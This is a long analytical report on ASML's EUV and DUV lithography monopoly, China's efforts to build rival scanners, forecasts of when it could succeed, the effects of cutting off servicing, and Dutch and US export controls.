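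A newcomer wouldn't need to match this. TSMC and others mass-produced advanced chips with 250 watts, so 250 watts is a better measure of when a rival source would start to weaken the lever. ASML's progress matters more for its customers, who can get more chips from each scanner, and for any rival that wants to sell machines outside its home country.

### What a newcomer could copy and what it would have to learn

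The basic method is easy to find. A 2006 patent application, *US Patent Pub No 20060192152*, discusses hitting tin with a carbon-dioxide laser and using pre-pulses. A patent filed then would normally have expired by now. Fomenkov and colleagues' paper shows how the lasers fit together and how conversion efficiency changes with the width of the flattened drop. Universities publish research on the plasma and train people who understand it. Jacobs's *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts* notes that several future ASML engineers spent time in the laboratory of Jorge Rocca, a laser physicist at Colorado State University.

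Copying the laser would take a large industrial effort. Trumpf's has 450,000 parts, weighs more than ten tonnes and takes about ten weeks to assemble, according to Winston (2026), in *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine*. Trumpf is ASML's only supplier of the laser, but Gigaphoton has also developed one, of more than 25 kilowatts, with Mitsubishi Electric.

A newcomer might also use a different type of laser. *Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-μm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas* (2021) reports tests of lasers with shorter wavelengths than the carbon-dioxide lasers used today. It suggests that one with a conversion efficiency of only 3% might use no more electricity overall than current systems do. Trumpf is therefore probably a weaker chokepoint than Zeiss.

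Droplet generators, collector protection and controls depend much more on experience. Some faults appear only after months of firing, and a full test of a trillion-pulse collector takes at least 230 days. Engineers can estimate wear from shorter tests, but those tests may miss faults that develop late. Running more machines reveals rare faults sooner. ASML's 85 scanners gave it up to 85 machine-years of experience every year, while a newcomer with two prototypes would get two machine-years.

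Gigaphoton's record gives a rough idea of how long it takes to copy the light source. The company already made light sources for lithography and knew from Cymer's results that the method worked. It had a 7-watt source in use in 2012. Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues (2017) reported that its pilot system ran at 113 watts in 2017 with a conversion efficiency of 5%, as good as ASML's, but was available only 64% of the time. They thought 89% was achievable. The long runs above 270 watts followed by 2022, about ten years after the 7-watt source, but did not prove that the source could work in a busy fab.

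A state-backed newcomer could accept lower standards than a commercial fab would, and it wouldn't need ASML's 92% availability to start making advanced chips. With a 250-watt source available only 70% of the time, a scanner would still average about 72 wafers an hour at the lower dose, which is more than a DUV machine can finish when a layer needs four exposures. The newcomer would have to replace collectors often and pay for the downtime.

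## How long a rival machine would take

A newcomer with good mirrors and a strong light source would still have to build a scanner around them and get it running in a fab. Estimates of when China will manage this range from 2028 to 2044, largely because forecasters are predicting different achievements.

### Is EUV the hardest chokepoint to replace?

According to TrendForce, leading figures in China's chip industry wrote in a February 2026 journal article that the United States was holding them back in three areas: chip-design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, particularly EUV.

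Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each supplier's percentage share and add the results, so a single seller scores 100² = 10,000 and four equal sellers score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the index for each step in the AI supply chain as of July 2026. The table adds immersion DUV, using the 2024 market shares (98.7% for ASML and 1.3% for Nikon) in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

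| Step | Largest suppliers | Index | Number of equal suppliers with the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML, 98.7% | 9,743 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Design software | Three firms, 74% together | 2,030 | 4.9 |

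The index measures who sells a product today, not how hard it would be for someone else to make it. EUV gets the maximum score because it has one seller. Gallium scores almost as high, but it is a by-product of common aluminium ores, and other countries produced it until recently and could build refineries again. Immersion DUV also scores almost as high, yet a Chinese company began making immersion machines in July 2026.

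A low score can also be misleading. If one government could block sales by all three leading suppliers of design software, a buyer would be nearly as vulnerable as if there were only one supplier.

China's experience with other chipmaking tools is a better test, because their makers have faced similar export controls and had similar state support. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs equipped mostly with Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have also sold far more since the controls began. In lithography, by contrast, SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometre scanner in 2011 and has sold almost none.

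This supports the view that lithography machines are the hardest fab tools to replace, but it doesn't show whether EUV is harder to replace than high-bandwidth memory or design software, which depend on different skills.

### What ASML needed and why its rivals gave up

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. The company told Reuters that it then needed nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology produced chips for sale in 2019 (*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). It shipped demonstration tools between 2006 and 2008, a fuller prototype in 2010 and a machine for volume production in 2017. Half of the 18 years between the first prototype and the first chips for sale came after the 2010 prototype.

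Nikon delivered the first DUV research tool to chipmakers in 1988, three years before ASML sold its first DUV machine. But Nikon and Canon both failed at the stage of making EUV reliable enough to earn money, according to the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. ASML could keep going partly because Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested in it.

Nikon and Canon's failure shows that expertise in older lithography is not enough to build an EUV machine. But both companies had to justify the expense to shareholders, and the American research consortium had excluded them. A government that wants its own machine for security reasons could continue long after a company would have stopped.

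### Four milestones

News reports often describe very different achievements as a Chinese EUV breakthrough.

| Milestone | What the newcomer has to get right | ASML | China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Source and vacuum system | By 2001 | Early 2025 |
| Printed wafer | Mirrors, mask and stages | By 2010 | None reported |
| Working chip | Alignment of many layers, resist and etching | By 2019 | None reported; official target 2028 |
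| Economic volume production | Yield, uptime, spare parts and cost | From 2019 | Most forecasts say after 2035 |

A lab can produce a working chip by discarding hundreds of bad ones and stopping the machine for repairs whenever necessary, but a commercial fab needs higher yields and less downtime. A state-backed fab could settle for yields and downtime between the two.

### China's EUV prototype

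Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Its account relies mainly on two people who know the project. They said the machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The team had failed to build a machine as small as ASML's and built a much larger one to get more power. It fills almost an entire factory floor.

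The main weakness is the optics. The team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. A state institute in Changchun found a way to bring the EUV light into the optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

The people who spoke to Reuters said that copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers on the project. Some of these engineers had recently retired, and recruits worked under false names so that others in the compound wouldn't know who they were. Around 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together while cameras record each desk. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers.

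The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The prototype is therefore useful for learning but weaker evidence of what China can manufacture, since salvaged parts could not equip an industry. Complete EUV machines are also hard to find second-hand. In 2026 ASML gave officials in Washington a list of 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 out of service, none of them in China, according to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*.

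The Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates refer to the third milestone in the table, not to volume production.

### Newer light sources

Langdao Silex, the start-up behind the 15-watt source of October 2026, was founded in 2024 by alumni of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It exhibited the source at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that the company appears to have measured the power at the plasma. ASML measures it at the intermediate focus, after most of the light has been lost.

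Langdao's other figures support the same conclusion. It uses a 1,000-watt laser and claims to convert more than 2% of that power into EUV light, or a little over 20 watts. To deliver 15 watts to a scanner, it would have to keep about three-quarters of that light, whereas ASML's 200-watt design kept only about a fifth. If Langdao's source lost as much light as ASML's, it would deliver 3 or 4 watts. A scanner using it could expose two or three wafers an hour, compared with about ten if the source delivered 15 watts.

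In November 2026 another Chinese start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million to develop a tin-based source, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). The source uses solid-state lasers instead of carbon-dioxide lasers, wider nozzles that should clog less often, and a collector made of many small mirrors rather than a single large one. The company's chief executive says the prototype can already help to inspect chips and develop photoresists. Both jobs need much less power than printing, but they matter to China, where domestic firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist even for DUV machines.

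Companies and officials can have reasons to exaggerate progress. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may want to persuade Washington that US restrictions are pointless (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University notes that state-funded projects also have to show results. In March 2025, for example, Chinese media said Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that no primary source confirmed the claim.

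### China's immersion machines

China is much further along with immersion DUV. The state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group began making immersion scanners in July 2026, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Aishengna has brought together teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a toolmaker linked to Huawei. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

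Twenty machines a year would be a small addition to the 300 or more ASML machines that China probably has. At that rate, replacing them all would take at least 15 years. The person who described the programme also said that the new machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that, a month before the news, the AI Futures Project had expected commercial-scale immersion DUV in China around the mid-2030s. The forecast was about when China would make 7-nanometre chips in large numbers on Chinese machines, not when the first machine would leave the factory. Some commentators thought the news had overturned it, but the forecasters already knew that SMIC was testing a 28-nanometre machine from Yuliangsheng and that mass production might start in 2027.

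They thought the 2027 machine would resemble one that ASML first shipped in 2009. ASML took another six years to sell a machine suited to 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC started producing those chips in volume three years after that. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is as good as ASML's 2009 one and China progresses at ASML's pace, China would reach the same points in 2032 and 2035. The AI Futures Project had estimated 2033 and 2036 from a similar comparison with ASML's older machines, so the July news brings its forecast forward by only about a year.

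SMEE also showed two new scanners in November 2026. HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* reports SMEE's claim that they are in volume production, with more than 90% Chinese components and uptime above 92%. They are dry machines that use longer wavelengths than immersion scanners, so they can't print advanced chips. They help SMEE with EUV mainly by giving it experience of keeping machines running in real fabs. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

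### Other ways to print fine patterns

Some developers hope to make EUV light without ASML's tin droplets. The American company xLight wants to use a particle accelerator to power a free-electron laser, in which fast electrons pass between magnets and give off light. Pipes would carry the light to scanners around a fab. In July 2025 xLight raised $40 million to finish the detailed design and start building a full-scale prototype, according to Evertiq's *xLight raises $40 million to build powerful chip-making laser* (2025). That December, the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to invest another $150 million in return for a stake.

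xLight's source is meant to work with ASML's scanners, so it would not create a complete rival machine. If it worked, Washington would gain another American component that it could control, and the scanners would still need Zeiss's mirrors.

Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on steady-state microbunching, a different accelerator method. They want to pack electrons circulating in a ring into bunches shorter than the wavelength of the light, so that the waves from different electrons reinforce one another. This would avoid tin debris, but the ring would be 100 to 150 metres around. The project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiong'an, near Beijing, though Tom's Hardware describes it as still academic. China would still need accurate mirrors to use the light.

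Substrate, another American start-up, is trying to build a complete X-ray lithography system. Researchers explored X-ray lithography in the 1990s, before the industry settled on EUV. Jacobs reports that Substrate and xLight have together attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in private and government funding. The AI Futures Project considers Substrate's plan the more speculative of the two. If Substrate succeeded, it could break ASML's monopoly without helping China, since the US government could restrict exports of the machines.

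Nanoimprint is the only one of these alternatives that customers can already buy. The machine presses a patterned template into liquid resist and hardens the resist with light, so it needs neither an EUV source nor projection mirrors. Canon put a nanoimprint machine on the market in 2023, saying it could make lines 14 nanometres wide, and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024.

In nanoimprint lithography, the template touches the wafer, so it can pick up dirt or damage and repeat the same defect on chip after chip. Lining up one layer precisely with the next is also hard. Memory chips can tolerate some defects because they include spare cells, so they suit nanoimprint better than AI processors do.

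### What forecasters expect

The table converts forecasts such as "within a decade" into calendar years.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chinese government target, reported by Reuters | Working EUV chips by 2028 | Wants to show that controls will fail |
| December 2025 | People close to the Shenzhen project | Working EUV chips by 2030 | Involved in or close to the work |
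| March 2026 | Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV and pre-commercial EUV by 2030 | Sells research on the chip industry |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | Commercial-scale EUV between 2037 and 2044 | Does not sell chipmaking equipment |
| September 2026 | UBS | Immersion DUV in volume by 2028 to 2031; EUV unlikely before 2036 | Bank advising investors |
| September 2026 | Frank Rohmund, Zeiss | EUV machine around 2041 | Supplies ASML and opposes wider controls |
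| October 2026 | Experts interviewed by Jo | Viable EUV machine unlikely before 2036 | Mostly academics |
| October 2026 | Langdao Silex | Its own light source on the market by 2029 to 2031 | Needs funding |

Rohmund called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" but said China's progress was hard to measure, Kyriasoglou and Engle report in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*. Zeiss and ASML have commercial reasons to favour both long and short estimates. A long estimate reassures their investors, but it weakens the companies' argument that wider controls would soon create a Chinese rival.

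ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that China's advanced chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind because it lacked EUV, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026). ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024. The range describes how far behind China is now. It doesn't forecast when China will build an EUV machine, since a follower can develop the same technology faster than the leader did.

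The AI Futures Project explained its method most fully. In one calculation, it counted 23 years from the American EUV consortium of 1997 to 2020, when TSMC first used EUV to make 5-nanometre chips commercially. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, and adding them to 2021, when China's commercial effort became serious, gives 2044.

Its other calculation treats the Shenzhen prototype as roughly equal to the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers needed 12 to 14 more years to make 5-nanometre chips in volume. Counting the same interval from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

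Both calculations rely on a single example, because only ASML has ever developed a commercial EUV machine. The comparison with the demonstration tools may also overstate how advanced the Shenzhen machine is. Research centres used ASML's tools to print test wafers, whereas the Chinese machine had only produced light, using some foreign parts. If it is closer to ASML's 2001 prototype, the same method gives 2044.

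UBS reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. According to TrendForce, its analysts noted a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and lasers but still placed China roughly where ASML stood in 2004. Patents indicate what engineers are working on but are a poor guide to how well a machine runs. If China matched ASML's pace from there, it would reach volume production around 2041.

The short forecasts are mostly compatible with the long ones. ASML needed nine years to get from its 2010 prototype to chips on sale. If the Shenzhen team makes a working chip in 2030 and then takes as long as ASML did, China would have chips on sale in 2039. If the team takes only half as long, that would happen in 2034 or 2035. So an announcement of a working chip in 2028 or 2030 would not by itself mean that the late-2030s forecasts were wrong.

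### What a follower saves

A Chinese team can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the liquid xenon that ASML tried as fuel for its light source before turning to tin. It can also hire people who have done the work before. In a 2021 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important need in chipmaking equipment, about as valuable as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined.

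Money is less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML. ASML's suppliers had to decide whether to invest in a technology that might never work. Chinese suppliers know that the government wants it, and the third phase of the state's main chip fund has $48 billion to spend, with lithography among its targets. They can also expect more demand, since Chinese chipmakers might want more than 100 machines a year for AI chips, while ASML sold tens a year at first.

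AI could shorten some of the work too. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and the AI Futures Project suggests that coding agents could already help write it. Better simulations might replace some experiments. But engineers would still need months to test a collector and would have to polish and measure every mirror.

### What it must still learn

The hardest things for a rival to copy from ASML are the optics and the experience of making the whole machine work. Zeiss and Trumpf were leaders in optics and lasers before they joined the EUV effort. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of universities and state institutes and have little experience of commercial production. A delay in one important part can hold up the machine even when every other part is ready.

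Chipmakers also have to learn to use a new machine. A faulty line on a wafer might come from the scanner, the resist, the mask or a later etching step, and engineers can find the cause only by running many wafers. A TSMC director responsible for EUV described the company and ASML as "one team". SMIC has much less experience at the leading edge, and its advanced processes already have low yields, which leaves fewer good wafers for testing. Export controls on measuring and deposition tools make it harder still to find and fix faults.

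Chinese fabs have little reason to do this work while they can buy ASML's machines, unless Beijing orders them to. Aishengna's first customers are therefore worth watching. If SMIC uses the new immersion scanners to make chips it sells, and orders more after running them for a year, Chinese toolmakers and fabs will have begun learning to solve production problems together. That would be better evidence of progress towards EUV than a new light source displayed at a trade fair.

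## What happens when servicing and spare parts stop

Until Chinese toolmakers can build good scanners in large numbers, Chinese fabs will rely on the ones they bought from ASML, and largely on ASML to keep them running. Supporters of the MATCH Act want to restrict that support, and some AI safety researchers want to use this dependence to enforce an international agreement. Both plans depend on how quickly a scanner deteriorates without ASML's support, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

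### What keeps a scanner running

A scanner has to place each pattern on top of the previous one to within a few nanometres. This alignment, called overlay, largely determines whether a DUV scanner can make advanced chips, according to *Lithography* by Graphien, a pseudonymous writer with decades in the industry. Overlay drifts as parts warm up and wear, so engineers keep measuring and correcting it. Many of ASML's improvements in overlay came from software, such as better correction methods. A fab that stopped getting updates would keep the software it had but miss later fixes.

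Other parts wear out or run out of supplies. A DUV scanner gets its light from a gas laser, which an ASML engineer replaces when it is exhausted. An EUV scanner needs new collectors because tin debris slowly spoils them. Even a collector that reached ASML's target of a trillion pulses would last only a little over a year if the source fired 60% of the time. Without replacements, an EUV scanner would probably lose much of its light within a year or two, even if nothing else broke.

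ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' fabs to calibrate the machines, swap parts and prevent faults, according to ChinaTalk. Yet Graphien says immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance, and much longer without new parts. Both can be true, because a commercial fab loses money whenever a machine stops and will pay engineers to save a few hours. A state-backed fab could tolerate more downtime.

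### Refusing help, detecting misuse and switching a machine off

ASML can refuse to help a customer, and it says it can detect when an EUV machine stops or loses its connection. According to anonymous sources, it can also switch one off remotely. The evidence for each of these powers is different, though people often conflate them.

The simplest option is for ASML to withhold its engineers, parts and updates from a fab. The machines will keep running until something fails or drifts too far out of specification, but it is uncertain how long that will take.

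The evidence that ASML can detect misuse comes mainly from ASML itself. The company says it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines, and that customers can't move one without its help. This monitoring would show that a machine had gone offline, but it might not reveal a fab that was secretly making more AI chips than an agreement allowed, because the machine would be in the right place and running normally. To detect that, inspectors would also need the fab's production records.

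The claim about remote disabling dates from May 2024, when Bloomberg reported that American officials had privately asked what would happen to TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) reports that ASML assured the Dutch government it could disable them remotely, and that TSMC gave the same assurance. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said ASML could force a shut-off as part of regular servicing and updates, according to the Bangkok Post's version of the story. ASML declined to comment to TNW (2024).

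Data Center Dynamics noted that nobody had disclosed how the shut-off would work. If ASML has to send a command, an invading army could disconnect the fab from the internet first. If each machine needs regular permission from ASML to keep running, disconnecting it would eventually stop it, but an ordinary network fault might do the same. Engineers with physical access to the machine might also find a way around the software.

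A shut-off would stop production without destroying the mirrors or the light source. China could still take the machine apart and study it, as engineers in Shenzhen have done with older ASML equipment.

Graphien also describes a milder option for DUV machines. ASML could send restricted scanners in China a software update that worsened their overlay to 2.5 nanometres, the level that export rules then allowed. The scanners could keep making ordinary chips, and ASML could restore their performance if the rules changed. ASML has not said it would do this, but a reversible downgrade would be more useful than a kill switch to a supplier that wanted to penalise a fab without closing it.

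### Did an EUV machine reach China?

ASML had to defend its tracking of EUV machines because Howard Lutnick suspected that one had reached China. After meeting him in April 2026, the company began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". According to the document, 314 EUV machines were in operation and 26 had been decommissioned, none of them in China. Bloomberg revealed the dispute on 19 June in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*.

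Separately, senior American officials, speaking anonymously, said they had evidence that ASML had sent China components that could be used in EUV machines and special equipment for transporting them. They refused to show Bloomberg any proof or to say whether they had evidence of a complete machine in China.

ASML denied the accusations, saying it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. Both sides could be telling the truth about components, because some parts may fit both EUV and DUV scanners, but that wouldn't explain the alleged transport equipment.

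Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in written answers on 10 July (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*) that the Dutch government saw no grounds for enforcement action at that time. He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence.

A complete EUV machine is unlikely to be in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) notes that an EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. Someone would have had to ship it unnoticed, hide the gap in ASML's records and run it without ASML's engineers. SMIC bought one EUV machine, but it is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* that every EUV machine the company has shipped is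 either in use and tracked or has come back to ASML in pieces.

But the count is ASML's own, and nobody has reported an independent check. One would be feasible, since inspectors who visited ten machines a day could see all 340, including the retired ones, in seven working weeks. They should look especially closely at the 26 retired machines, because ASML counts only whole machines and a buyer could hide a few modules much more easily than a whole scanner.

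Fouquet also said that ASML has no staff in China trained on EUV, because it separates employees who can see EUV technology from those who cannot. That doesn't cover people who have left the company, and Reuters found former ASML engineers working on the Shenzhen prototype.

The American government is friendly to ASML's home country and still didn't take its word. Rival governments in an AI agreement would be even less likely to accept such assurances, so they would need to inspect the machines themselves.

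### How many DUV machines China has

China's DUV machines are the closest test of what happens when support stops. Published counts of these machines range from about 300 to 1,400, mainly because they include different equipment.

IO+ reported in October 2026 that more than 300 DUV machines were probably running in Chinese fabs. In December, Hindustan Times gave an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Shen Bo, ASML's manager for China, gave a figure of 1,400 in 2023, but it combines DUV lithography machines with metrology machines, which measure wafers instead of printing on them. A figure of 600 also circulated, but Tom's Hardware later called it a mistranslation in *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*.

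The two lower counts probably cover only or mostly immersion scanners, which cost more than the older dry machines. If the $13 billion that Chinese firms spent on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 paid for the roughly 170 added since the end of 2023, each cost about $76 million. That is more than the average price of ASML's non-EUV machines in 2025, which was at most €46 million.

So 340 scanners is the better figure for judging how a servicing ban would affect advanced chips, though some of those scanners make ordinary chips. The figure of 1,400 is closer to the number of machines ASML services in China, but it is probably out of date.

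### What the rules already restrict

The American ban on servicing restricted equipment in China doesn't apply to Dutch engineers, but American rules still affect ASML's work there. Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, said in 2024 that the company could service a limited number of restricted machines only if it used no American parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

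The Netherlands requires licences for physical goods but not for technical services, according to Graphien. An ASML engineer could therefore visit a Chinese fab without a Dutch licence but might need one for a replacement module.

Fortune (2024) reported in April that the US government was pressing the Dutch to go further and stop ASML from repairing machines in China. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report from that August that the Dutch would let licences for maintenance and spare parts for the best immersion machines lapse at the end of the year. The Dutch trade minister, Klever, denied that the government wanted to restrict exports. She wrote in *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (Klever, 2024) that officials would judge each application separately, and she would not reveal how many licences for parts existed.

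Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that some machines might be inoperable by 2025. But SMIC was still using DUV scanners to make Huawei's Ascend 950 processors in December 2026. SMIC may still have been receiving spare parts, so this doesn't show that the scanners can run without support.

The withdrawal of American toolmakers is a better comparison, because China's advanced fabs still make chips without their help. But Chinese firms can make good etching and deposition tools, so the fabs had local expertise and some replacements. The fabs have much less of both in lithography.

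A servicing ban alone would cost ASML fairly little. According to IO+, ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. In November, IO+ attributed to finance chief Roger Dassen the claim that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15%. That would be more than €4.5 billion of its 2025 sales, over three times its estimated service revenue in China. AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* attributes the same percentages to Bank of America, but for a ban on both sales and servicing of immersion machines, which is much more plausible.

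### How fast output would fall

| Source | What would happen without support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IO+ | Yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months | None given |
| ChinaTalk | All the tools could be inoperable within a year | Unnamed experts |
| Tom's Hardware | Some machines might be inoperable within the first year | The writer's judgement |
| Graphien | Machines would run for months without maintenance and much longer without parts, but eventually stop | Long experience in lithography |

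None of these estimates comes from a published test, and they don't all describe the same thing. A scanner with poor overlay can keep printing wafers while more and more of the chips on them fail, so yields could fall well before the machines stop. ChinaTalk doubts the experts it cites and expects Chinese fabs to keep going.

Output would also depend on how well fabs could repair scanners with parts from broken ones. Suppose a country has 300 scanners and each year a tenth of them break down for want of a foreign part. Without repairs, about 219 would still work after three years. If engineers could strip one broken scanner to fix four others, about 282 would still work.

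Stripping one scanner to repair others works only if different parts fail in different machines. If the same laser module wears out in every scanner, the stripped machine's module will be worn out too. A ban would then do far more damage, unless someone else could supply the module. So the number of ASML scanners in China matters less than which parts fail most often and who else can make them.

### What Chinese firms could do without ASML

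ASML hires most of its field engineers for China locally, and ChinaTalk expects them to stay there if the company leaves. Chinese fabs could pay them more to keep fixing the same machines. The specialists ASML flies in for some of the more difficult jobs would be harder to replace.

Parts are probably the bigger problem. A ban might not stop the Japanese firm Gigaphoton from selling lasers for ASML's scanners, depending on how governments wrote and enforced it. The Chinese company RSLaser might also supply them. Unauthorised makers already sell copies of many parts for chipmaking tools. Chinese fabs have already begun to learn how to work without ASML. According to Tom's Hardware, they use grey-market components and reverse engineering to improve the overlay and speed of older DUV machines.

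A ban could speed up that learning. In December 2026, Graphien told Hindustan Times that ASML's scanners would probably pass to Aishengna, the state-owned company that now builds China's immersion machines. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and study the data stored in them. It would learn how the machines behave after years in a fab, which is hard to learn from a new prototype.

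A full cut-off would also make ASML lose track of the machines. In 2024 Graphien wrote that no Chinese company could run the restricted scanners in secret, because ASML accounted for every one. That would no longer be true if ASML's engineers left and the fabs disconnected their scanners. Governments would know less about where the machines were and how much they produced, and ASML could no longer downgrade them remotely. Threatening to withdraw support, by contrast, preserves both powers as long as the customer cooperates.

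The December compromise on the MATCH Act would require a licence for servicing instead of forbidding it, so officials could approve basic maintenance on condition that a fab kept its scanners connected and let ASML report on them. A fab that was making chips for Huawei might still refuse.

### What would settle the question

If servicing and parts are cut off, the most useful measure would be how many good wafers Chinese fabs get from the ASML scanners they already own. Researchers could compare fabs that lost support with those that kept it, such as the Korean memory makers' plants in China, which the bill partly exempts. They would need to follow both groups for at least two years, because stockpiled parts would hide the early effects.

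Researchers could then compare the lost output with what Chinese toolmakers added. If a ban disabled a tenth of China's 340 machines each year, China would lose 34 a year. The 20 or so that Aishengna plans to build in 2027 would not replace that loss, even if they were as good as ASML's. If only 2% failed, China would lose about seven and have a net gain. To show that the ban itself had helped Aishengna, researchers would need to show that it built more or better scanners than it had planned before the ban.

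Fabs would have little reason to publish these figures, and ASML could no longer collect them. Prices for second-hand ASML parts in China would give an early indication. If prices kept rising, fabs would probably be running short of parts. If prices rose and then fell while the scanners kept working, Chinese suppliers would probably have learned to make them.

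## Which governments can block a sale

Any plan to restrict EUV scanners, parts or servicing needs a government with the legal power to block them, and three governments have such power. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, the United States can cut off American parts, and Germany licenses what Zeiss and Trumpf send outside the EU. Popular accounts often get these powers wrong, especially those of the United States.

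### How China's first EUV order fell through

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law required a licence for many foreign-made products going to China if American components made up more than 25% of their value, which for this $150 million machine meant more than $37.5 million. According to one of Reuters' sources, the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American content fell short of the threshold.

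Washington therefore had to persuade the Dutch. Officials from the two countries held at least four rounds of talks, some at the Dutch embassy in Washington. When Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, visited the Netherlands in June 2019, he urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. On 18 July, when Rutte visited the White House, American officials gave him a classified report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

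ASML's licence had already expired, unused, on 30 June. The Dutch government did not issue a new one in the eight weeks it normally takes to consider a renewal, and in January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new request. The Hague let the licence lapse and did not withdraw it after Rutte's visit, contrary to what Casteels writes. The Dutch did allow ASML to ship its best EUV tools to Chinese customers for some months in 2018 and 2019, though The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) repeats another common claim, that they never have.

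The Dutch government could block the sale without formally refusing it. More than two years later, ASML's chief executive was still telling investors that the decision was up to the government (Hetzner 2021, *‘Gone too far’*).

### How the controls spread to DUV machines

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking tools to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. Those rules left out most of ASML's Dutch-made scanners, so the US government pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls, and both did in 2023.

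The Dutch rule took effect that September. It required a licence for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better, which meant the NXT:2000i and later models. OODA Loop reported that ASML had licences to ship until the end of the year but didn't expect to get any for January. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed on 1 January that the government had partly revoked an existing licence for the NXT:2050i and 2100i.

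In October 2023 the US government changed its own rules to cover two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. It cut the threshold for US content in such machines from 25% to zero when they were going to certain advanced Chinese fabs, so a single controlled American part was enough to require a US licence. But the rule, section 734.4(a)(3) of the US Export Administration Regulations, exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself.

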